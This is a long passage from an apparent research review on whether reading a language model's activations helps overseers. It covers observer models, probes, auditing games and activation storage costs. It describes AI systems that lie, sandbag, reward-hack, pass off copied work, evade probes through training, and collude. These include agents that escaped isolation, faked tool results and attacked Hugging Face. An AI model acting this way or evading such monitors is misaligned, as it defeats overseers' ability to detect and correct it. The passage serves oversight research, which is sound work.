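*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a second model in this way. The learner is Qwen3.6-27B in its ordinary role as an assistant, and the researchers added another role, the observer, to the same network. At any point in a conversation, an overseer can ask the observer a question, such as whether the assistant lied in its last message. The assistant never sees the question or the answer.

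When a language model processes a question at the end of a conversation, its layers draw on what they computed for the earlier tokens. The observer therefore uses the transcript's activations just as the assistant does when writing its next word, without receiving them as a separate record. An outside overseer has to interpret the learner's internal representations, but the observer runs on weights that already use them.

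Training began with about 25,000 questions of each of two kinds. For the first kind, the observer saw a user's request and predicted something about the reply, such as its opening words. Another model wrote the correct answers after reading five of the assistant's replies to the request. For the second kind, the researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. They saved its reply and deleted the instruction, and the observer then answered questions about the reply, such as whether it did what the user had asked. A later stage of reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason before answering. Questions in this stage included how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. During most of training, additional steps kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

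The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that it hadn't trained on.

- **Sycophancy (1,500 cases).** The assistant judges whether the author of an anecdote was in the wrong, after the user has given an opinion. The observer must say whether the verdict would have been different without that opinion.
- **Lies under harm pressure (146 cases).** The user says they want to build a weapon, then asks a harmless chemistry or biology question. The assistant sometimes gives an answer it doesn't believe.
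- **Reward hacking (40 cases).** The assistant works on coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass, and the observer judges one proposed action.
- **False claims (400 cases).** The assistant sometimes says that it has run code when it hasn't, or that it is human.
- **Value leakage (262 cases).** The assistant estimates a number, such as how many spots all living giraffes have. The observer must say whether an irrelevant stake, such as a bet that sends money to a good or bad cause, would push the estimate up or down.

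Most of the known answers come from asking the same question repeatedly. For sycophancy, the researchers asked each question in three neutral wordings, five times each. They kept a question only if the assistant gave the same verdict at least four times out of five for every wording. Then they added an opinion opposite to that verdict and asked five more times. If the assistant switched at least four times, they counted it as sycophantic.

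| Method | Built from Qwen3.6-27B | Trained on the observer's questions | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Yes | Yes | 0.907 |
| Assistant given the same training in its own role | Yes | Yes | 0.877 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | Yes | No | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | No | No | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | No | 0.796 |
| Qwen3.6-27B reading the transcript as an outsider | Yes | No | 0.793 |
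| Asking the assistant directly | Yes | No | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model | No | Yes | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model | No | Yes | 0.647 |

Access to activations did little by itself. When a user asks the assistant directly, it can draw on the same activations as the observer, but both it and the activation oracle scored below GLM-5.3, which saw only text. The observer did better because it had both the access and training in how to answer.

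The observer's lead over honesty training is also narrower than it appears in the table. When prompted to answer honestly, the honesty-trained assistant scored 0.884. It slightly beat the observer on sycophancy and on lies under harm pressure. Nearly all of the observer's remaining lead came from value leakage, where the observer scored 0.890 and the assistant 0.767.

### What the control models show

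A model has *privileged access* if it can use information about its own workings that an outsider with the same evidence can't recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, hypothesises that a model that interprets itself can, given suitable questions, reach intermediate computations that nobody can reliably recover from its outward behaviour.

To test whether access to the assistant's internals improves oversight, the researchers trained Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super on the same questions about Qwen3.6-27B as the observer, but without its weights. Both scored far lower than the observer. (The detailed results put Inkling-Small's best average at 0.663, not 0.684, which makes little difference to the comparison.) The researchers conclude that access to the internals does improve oversight.

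The scores on individual tests make this less convincing. On false claims about running code or being human, Inkling-Small scored 0.627 in its best run. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the transcript alone, so lack of internal access doesn't explain Inkling-Small's failure. Inkling-Small also scored only 0.550 on reward hacking, although the transcript includes the assistant's stated reasons for its action. These two tests account for about two-thirds of the gap between its average and the observer's. On lies under harm pressure, Inkling-Small beat the observer, 0.851 to 0.814. It may just have learned the task badly, and GLM-5.3 trained on the same questions would have been a stronger control.

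The sycophancy and value leakage results are better evidence for privileged access. The observer scored 0.863 on sycophancy and 0.890 on value leakage, while Inkling-Small scored 0.615 and 0.673. GLM-5.3 scored only 0.697 on a set of 400 sycophancy cases. Both tests depend on what the assistant would have said in other circumstances, which a transcript may not reveal.

But the observer shares the assistant's tendencies, so it may have worked out how the assistant would answer without the user's opinion, rather than finding the answer in a record of what happened. In the reward-hacking test, the researchers removed the intermediate steps before showing the observer the proposed action. The observer therefore worked from different activations from those that had produced the action, yet it scored 0.985. When training it on hidden traits, the researchers had also deleted the instruction that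 caused the behaviour. Shared weights seem to help on some tests, but the study doesn't establish that the observer reads the original computation. The researchers leave open whether it introspects or has just become good at predicting the assistant.

In another test, the methods were given only the user's request and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply that would follow. The activation oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. The oracle had been trained on similar predictions, which probably helped, but here the activations do contain information about the reply before it is written.

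The evidence comes from one model, and the method's developers ran the tests. The reward-hacking score is based on 20 hacks and 20 honest actions. All the scores above come from the probabilities that each method assigned to possible answers without reasoning first. When the observer reasoned and then stated a probability, its mean AUROC fell to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. The researchers think this is mainly because a single stated number carries less information than the underlying probabilities. They also sampled the assistant's transcripts with its reasoning mode off, so they couldn't compare the observer with an overseer that reads a full chain of thought.

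Unexpectedly, training the observer made the assistant easier to monitor. The score from asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the activation oracle's score rose from 0.796 to 0.849. GLM-5.3 improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so a change in the visible text is probably not the main reason. But the assistant's replies had also become shorter, and only 34% of the training answers about its replies in the hidden-trait set still matched what it wrote. An overseer used throughout training would face this problem continually, because the learner would keep changing.

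### Is a model better at judging itself than at judging a similar model?

Results from other studies of privileged access differ. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe three aspects of a target model's internal workings. The target explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones. Among the other models, those more similar to the target were more accurate.

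Similarity between models could also explain that pattern. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models predicted the outputs of similar models better, but had no further advantage when predicting their own. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super come from different families than Qwen3.6-27B, so the observer's lead over them could reflect similarity. A closely related Qwen model trained on the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

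Some tests find no privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing whether a model judges the temperature of its own text better than another model that sees the same text, as it should if it has access to its own state. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a linear probe could match models' performance on the introspection tasks it studied. The probe used only input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. Success on such a task therefore doesn't show that a model has inspected its own later computation.

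The difference between the same model and a similar one matters less in oversight than in philosophy, because a developer can usually copy the learner and train the copy to answer questions. But an overseer built from another model, so that it doesn't share the learner's faults, would lose whatever advantage comes from similarity.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, the flaw was a hidden objective of exploiting known biases in reward models. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises it, several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. The game therefore can't show how much access to activations contributed.

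*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception.

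The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers but also wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. The text-based methods failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the real answers of a weaker model. Probes gave a better signal, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But the planted habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust them. With only two sandbaggers and one blue team, the game doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much probes help.

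In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test restored both sandbaggers to full performance on that test. Some honest models improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. So the most effective method in the game needed access to the weights but didn't involve reading activations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and taught the models not to confess. The agent could talk to a model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

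The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had no access to the target's internals. With this tool, another model wrote many openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. The effect of the five internal tools, which included activation oracles and sparse feature dictionaries, depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

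- If the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the milder training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- If it had learned from example conversations, again with the milder training, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%.
- With stronger training against confession, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

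Some gains were much larger than the averages. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model and in 14 with an activation oracle, but the tool that had the model continue plain text succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in up to 15 of 16 runs.

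Sometimes the agent failed to use a helpful clue from a tool. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected results. The feature dictionary listed concepts about the format of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of such clues. The oracle and the dictionary also read activations from 50 generic prompts, on which the model may not have shown its planted behaviour. An overseer that scores a particular action has the activations for that action, so *AuditBench* may understate how useful activations would be to such an overseer.

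### Causes of ordinary behaviour

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find in activations. Narrow training often leaves a concept active where nothing in the prompt suggests it, as with the secret words in the Taboo models, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. Ordinary mistakes don't leave this kind of clue, because their cause is usually in the prompt.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three internal tools on ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and the parameter names misled it about the range of numbers the function could return. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

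They collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit to a prompt would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the frequency by at most 15. A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other versions of the predictor could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse feature dictionary.

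None of the tools helped. Across all the settings tested, the change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with a second learner, with predictors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The result is notable because Karvonen led the original work on activation oracles, and all three of his co-authors helped develop the autoencoders.

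The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected them. Among the true claims, the autoencoder stated an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An overseer with the transcript can already see that a function has parameters called max and min, but it needs to know whether those names caused the mistake. The researchers can't tell whether activations lack this information or the tools fail to extract it.

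An easier way to find the cause is to edit the prompt and run the learner again. The predictor couldn't do this in the test because it would have given away the answer, but a real overseer often can. Internal tools would matter more for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected the learner's choice.

Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether decoders suggest explanations that an overseer wouldn't otherwise consider. In Anthropic's audit, an autoencoder had led researchers to the faulty training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian. Given only a description of the problem, two earlier Claude models also suggested this cause. Opus 4.1 included it among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The decoder may still have helped the researchers decide which guess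 to investigate.

As another check for privileged access, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that other model did. Both models had learned the task in this check, and the result contrasts with the large gap between the observer and the control models.

### When the words are the same

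Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to holding the text fixed. Their two models both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. They removed the written reasoning, so an overseer that sees only text had no basis for telling the lie from the honest answer. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

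In their comparison on agents with hidden side tasks, the probe's AUROC only narrowly beat that of the best text monitor, and the gap was even smaller in a second set of tasks (0.980 against 0.976). But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and an overseer watching for rare sabotage can use only thresholds that give few false alarms. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

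Part of that gap may again arise because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the text monitors weren't. The text monitors also didn't have access to the agent's reasoning, and several leading commercial models did worse than they might have because their providers blocked many of the requests.

An overseer that reads only the transcript can judge behaviour better than one with access to activations if the transcript includes the learner's reasoning. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie about hidden behaviours, a language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while their best probe had 0.65. The comparison favours the transcript reader, because the researchers had selected models that discussed their hidden behaviour openly in their reasoning. Still, the transcript may be all an overseer needs when a learner writes down what it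 is hiding.

Text can also be enough if the overseer knows something the learner won't say. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models from China that repeat false official statements about politically sensitive events. On all but the smallest model, their probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers by reading them. The probe would help an overseer that had learned the same false statements, because the probe could detect a lie without the overseer knowing the facts.

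Internal access has helped most in detecting false denials of a hidden goal and sabotage by an agent without visible reasoning. An observer that shares the learner's weights has also done better than text monitors at recognising when a user's opinion or an irrelevant stake would change an answer. Activation oracles have helped find some planted behaviours and predict a reply before the learner writes it. A strong reader of the transcript already makes almost no mistakes in judging false claims about having run code. Current tools have added nothing to what the transcript shows about the causes of ordinary errors.

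## What practical obstacles keep activations from informing an overseer?

Researchers who experiment with probes and decoders usually pick a layer, a few tokens and a reader built for the model they are studying. By contrast, an overseer in ALBA would have to score every action of a learner that keeps changing, including actions at the end of very long tasks. It would need a manageable record of activations, tools that still fit the learner and someone to use them. An overseer outside the company that trained the learner would also need that company's permission.

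### The size of the record

Llama 3.3 70B, the open model in the sandbagging game, has 80 layers and computes a list of 8,192 numbers for each token at every layer. If it works on a task for 100,000 tokens, these lists contain

80 × 8,192 × 100,000 ≈ 65.5 billion numbers

At two bytes per number, the activations take up 131 GB. The transcript takes up about 400 kB at four bytes per token, so the activations are more than 300,000 times as large. The 131 GB doesn't include what the network computes within each layer. Every layer of this model has 28,672 neurons, units that each produce one number per token, and saving their values would add 459 GB.

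Translating activations into words still leaves a very long record. A natural language autoencoder generates a few hundred tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per description, covering a single layer for a 100,000-token transcript would produce 30 million tokens of text, so a developer has to choose what to keep.

| What the developer keeps | Size for 100,000 tokens | What an overseer can miss |
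|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 131 GB | Steps within a layer |
| One layer, every token | 1.6 GB | Anything that is easier to read at another layer |
| One layer, 50 random tokens | 0.8 MB | Anything that shows up only briefly |
| One probe score per token | 0.2 MB | Anything the probe wasn't built to detect |
| The text, with the weights stored separately | 0.4 MB | Nothing, if the text and weights are complete |

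The best layer to read depends on the question. Secret words, for example, were often easier to read in earlier layers than in the one the researchers first chose. The choice of tokens matters even when building the tool used to read activations. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a layer by estimating how small changes in its activations would affect the model's later computation, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens give very noisy estimates, which spoil the average. Their version sorts the activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It recovered intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

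Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a learner's decision to cheat is visible at only 10 of its 100,000 tokens, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them. Saving the activations just before each tool call is more sensible, but the learner may have made its decision thousands of tokens earlier. Another option is to average over a whole turn of the conversation, as a project in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) does for sparse feature dictionaries. With turns of 1,000 tokens, this would cut the 131 GB to 131 MB, but it could also dilute a short signal, which is why the averaging probe for Gemini missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

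### Storing or recomputing

A developer can run a probe while the learner works, save the probe's scores, and discard the activations. This saves storage, but an overseer who thinks of a new question a week later has no activations left to examine.

The alternative to storing activations is to keep the text and recompute them when someone needs them. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB, little more than the full activation record of one long task, and a single copy is enough for every transcript the model produced. Recomputing is also faster than generating the original text, because the model can process many tokens of finished text at once instead of generating them one by one.

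Recomputing activations requires the exact version of the learner and everything it read, so a developer who updates the learner every few hours would have to keep many sets of weights. Recomputing also happens after the action. That would be early enough for ALBA, whose overseer scores actions the learner has already taken, but too late for a monitor meant to block actions.

### When the learner changes

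Further training can change a learner's activations so that a probe stops working, and a new alarm threshold will not always repair it. Suppose a probe for recitation subtracts 2 from the first of two activations, does not use the second, and raises an alarm if the result is positive. The activations are (4, 1) when the learner recites and (1, 1) when it composes, so the probe gives 2 and −1 and raises an alarm only for recitation. After more training, the activations are (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1). The probe now gives −0.5 and −3.5, so it still ranks recitation higher but never raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −2 would repair it. If training had instead changed the activations to (1, 4) and (1, 1), the probe would give −1 in both cases because it does not use the activation that differs, and no threshold would help.

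Some evidence suggests that activation readers still work after a model is lightly retrained. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles only on the original models, yet the oracles could name some of the secret words that later training had put into the Taboo models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in retrained models with the same neurons in the originals and concluded that retraining reuses functions the neurons had already acquired. If that is generally true, a tool that can interpret the original model should keep much of its usefulness after retraining.

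This support is indirect, since the comparison was between neurons and didn't measure how well an old probe or decoder worked on the new model. The retrained models also had narrow planted faults, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and long reinforcement learning on many tasks could change a network much more.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. What a model writes can therefore change a lot while much of its internal content stays in place, and a reader built before the change might still find knowledge that no longer appears in the transcripts.

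A probe's weights are meaningless when applied to a successor trained from scratch, because nothing in training makes the 500th neuron of one network have the same function as the 500th neuron of another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer who rebuilds a probe can reuse labels that describe a user's request, but labels for the learner's own conduct have to come from new transcripts, and reliable labels of this kind are already scarce.

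The overseer has to decide how often to check the model within a single training run. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme close to ALBA, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult a copy of the model. Whenever the developers update that copy, the person uses it, along with tools for examining networks, to check the model for deception. This makes the overseer at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. But the model may still become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do the same things. Hubinger also thinks the checks must be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, because a model that is already deceptive might hide it. Frequent checks are difficult with a decoder that takes a long training run to build.

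At the start of training, an overseer can learn almost nothing from a learner's activations. The weights are random, so the activations don't yet represent novels, tests or overseers, and a decoder copied from the network couldn't write a sentence. In practice, the overseer has to wait until the learner has trained on a large amount of text. Any bad habits the learner picks up before then will already be present at the first check.

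### Too much for people to read

People already struggle to read agents' transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software vulnerabilities. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They estimated that this used about $400,000 of computing credits.

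The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

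GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied to protect the others, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. A person who doubts a model's analysis of a transcript can at least read the disputed passage, but checking a model's interpretation of activations usually means asking another model.

### Oversight assistants

An oversight assistant is an AI system that specialises in examining other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, proposes training one on a vast number of experiments, much as ordinary language models learn from a vast amount of text.

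Each experiment is a short computer program that does something to the learner and measures the result. The main example tests when the learner sandbags. The program takes a description of a type of task, has a language model write 20 tasks that fit it, and gives each one to the learner twice, once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]" and once without. Another model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program prints whether the unlabelled replies scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, followed by the description of the task.

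The order of printing matters. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so a model trained on this output learns to guess the type of task from the fact that the learner sandbagged. By Bayes' rule, the right guess satisfies

P(task type | gap > 1.5) ∝ P(gap > 1.5 | task type) × P(task type)

Suppose 90% of the descriptions are of essays, which produce such a gap 1% of the time, and 10% are of chemistry problems, which produce one 40% of the time. Given a gap, the probability that the description is of a chemistry problem is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.009), or about 82%. A trained assistant could immediately propose chemistry problems, and the overseer could run the program to check.

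Activations are another kind of measurement in this scheme. A program might compute the average difference between the learner's activations when it agrees with a user's false claim and when it corrects the claim, and the assistant would have to predict the result. To save space, Transluce suggests feeding in the activations from all the learner's layers at one position as a single token. For Llama 3.3 70B, each such token would represent 655,360 numbers.

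A major advantage of this training data is that it needs no human labels, because the program's output serves as the answer. That output correctly reports what happened in the experiment, but it may not match what the overseer wanted to know. For example, the sandbagging program finds only sandbagging that a crude label provokes, and it relies on another model's assessment to measure skill. Transluce also warns that unnatural inputs would lead the assistant to guess poorly, because it learns P(task type) from the inputs in the training data.

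The plan calls for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, which means a billion experiments on one learner. If each needed 40 replies, as the sandbagging example does, the learner would write 40 billion replies, although many would need fewer. Some of the results would go out of date whenever the learner changed.

So far, this assistant is only a design. Transluce has an encouraging result on a smaller problem, describing what makes individual neurons active. It trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to write these descriptions, scoring each one by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. The trained model did better than GPT-4, a much larger general model, which supports the idea that an overseer's assistant needn't be as capable as the learner in every respect. But a neuron's activity is easy to measure, unlike a learner's reason for an action.

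### Debate with transparency tools

A second model could also help by debating the first. One of Hubinger's 11 proposals is debate with transparency tools. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes to the human judge, and can use the tools to support its case with evidence from inside the network.

Debate would help an overseer with 65.5 billion numbers mainly because the debaters would do the searching. Suppose the learner submits a story and one debater claims it is a disguised copy. The debater could point to layer 30 at token 52,310, where it says the learner was recalling an old novel. The judge would then need to examine 8,192 numbers, and could also ask for the novel's title and compare the two texts. If the story is original, the other debater can show that the comparison fails. The judge would accept a story as original when a debater with every reason to find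 a problem has failed to show one.

This works only if the opponent can find the evidence. Christiano suggested in his work on universality that a debater sharing the learner's weights may have an advantage in finding it. Such a debater may also share the learner's blind spots, though, and the judge still needs a reliable way to interpret the 8,192 numbers. Current decoders could add to the problem, because a debater can choose which of their outputs to show. If a decoder invents an incriminating detail at one token in 10,000, a 100,000-token task gives a dishonest debater about ten to choose from. The opponent could point out that the decoder finds nothing similar at nearby tokens, but the judge would then have to choose between two readings of numbers that neither side can explain.

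Debate helps most when the activations lead to something outside the network that a person can check, such as a book or a faulty training example, and much less with questions like whether the learner suspected it was being tested. Hubinger compares the proposals by argument, without experiments, so it is still unclear how well debaters could use a real record of activations.

### What outside investigators can see

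The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had unusually good access to text. They received unredacted transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

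There is no sign that anyone examined activations. Henry's personal blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) reports that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own 51-page report. A word search can't rule out unpublished work inside OpenAI.

Saving all the activations in advance would have taken about 3.4 million GB if the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens and the model had the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. Recomputing them would be more practical for anyone with the weights, but the transcripts have gaps, and nobody can recompute activations for missing text. When an agent's isolated environment was reset, its recent activity could vanish from both the transcript and the agent's own memory.

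Faked tool results would do less harm to such a reconstruction. About 7% of the transcripts contain them, because the agents had learned to make one command look like another. The agent read the same false output that appears in the transcript, so recomputing from the transcript would still give the right activations. A probe might then show that the agent knew the output was false.

However, many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and the most immediate failure was that nobody was reading what they wrote. One agent considered giving the scorer a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory". According to OpenAI, in a passage Henry quotes, the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time.

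Activations might have been more useful for questions about causes. For example, the agents worried that a scorer would read their actions, but seemed unconcerned that it could also read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, or from a paper about the tasks. The investigation did not cover the training process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Using activations to answer that would require saved versions of the model from different points in training.

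Henry suggests that outsiders who can't get the weights run a smaller open model on the same text and read its activations. This could reveal that a passage is about stealing credentials, but it would be weak evidence of what the original model intended, because the smaller model's activations had no part in choosing the action.

Access has since widened a little. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as saying that assessors will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. thezvi welcomes the agreements but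 argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### What the developers plan to do

Anthropic has moved its interpretability research towards monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team historically aimed above all to fully understand how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, both in training and in use. The team considers this urgent because it expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. It wants to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations directly.

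The other priority is finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says the team has put significant effort into investigating incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic can study that because it has the weights, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account.

The approach described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* relies more on behaviour. It uses fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. None of these methods requires reading activations, although Goodfire's work may add that.

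Google already uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The team was referring to large models that reason at length and act as agents in complex environments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description.

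Neel Nanda, who leads that team, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks contributed nothing to one of the field's most useful results so far, on models that recognise tests. That result came from subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. Henry describes an experiment of this kind in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers computed directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, in some cases just by comparing the model's activations on a sentence that called the scenario fictional with those on one that called it real. When they pushed the model's activations away from such directions, it mentioned suspecting a test less often, and with some of them it misbehaved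 in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, which was no higher than its predecessor's rate. Random directions had neither effect. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

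## What happens when the learner is trained on the verdicts of an overseer that reads its activations?

In most of the tests described so far, the learner had finished training before anyone read its activations. In ALBA, however, the overseer's verdict is the training signal. Christiano's second reservation is that training can then raise the score either by improving the learner's action or by changing how its computation looks to the overseer.

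Suppose a learner can write an original story worth 6 or rewrite an old masterpiece, which the overseer mistakes for new work and scores at 9. The overseer then adds a probe that checks the learner's activations for recitation, and gives 0 to any story the probe flags. Original stories now score best only if the probe catches every copy, because any copy it misses still earns 9. What the learner ends up doing depends on how hard it is to find a copy the probe misses, and on how the training algorithm uses the verdict.

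### Two routes from the score to the activations

Let π(a) be the probability that the learner writes text *a*, *h* the activations it computes while writing it, and S(a, h) the overseer's score. The symbol ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the learner's weights. The effect on the average score has two parts:

∇E[S(a, h)] = E[S(a, h) · ∇log π(a)] + E[∇S(a, h)]

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely, while the second changes the activations behind each text without changing the text itself. To use the second term, the training algorithm has to work out how each activation affects the verdict by passing gradients through the reader. This is easy for a linear probe because its weights specify each activation's effect. Training could then lower a story's recitation score while leaving its wording unchanged.

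Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as a plain number, so it leaves out the second term but keeps the first. If a few copied stories happen to get past the probe, training still favours them, even though the algorithm has no information about how the probe works.

Developers can also run the reader on a frozen copy of the learner, saved before this stage of training. The copy processes the learner's finished text, and the reader examines the copy's activations. Changes to the learner's weights can then affect the verdict only through the text. But the overseer then sees how an earlier model reads the story, not how the current learner wrote it. If the learner picked up its habit of copying after developers saved the frozen model, that model's activations may contain no trace of the habit.

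Researchers disagree about how much it helps to block gradients from passing through the probe. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda is less worried about a probe in the reward if no gradients pass through it, though he thinks training could still break the probe. A commenter expects the opposite, arguing that gradients through one probe would probably disable only that probe, while reinforcement learning might produce a learner that many probes fail to catch. Nanda replied that he would rather do the experiments.

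### A lie detector that helps to label the data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind, run at FAR.AI. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one conversation, a company's chatbot has a log showing that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

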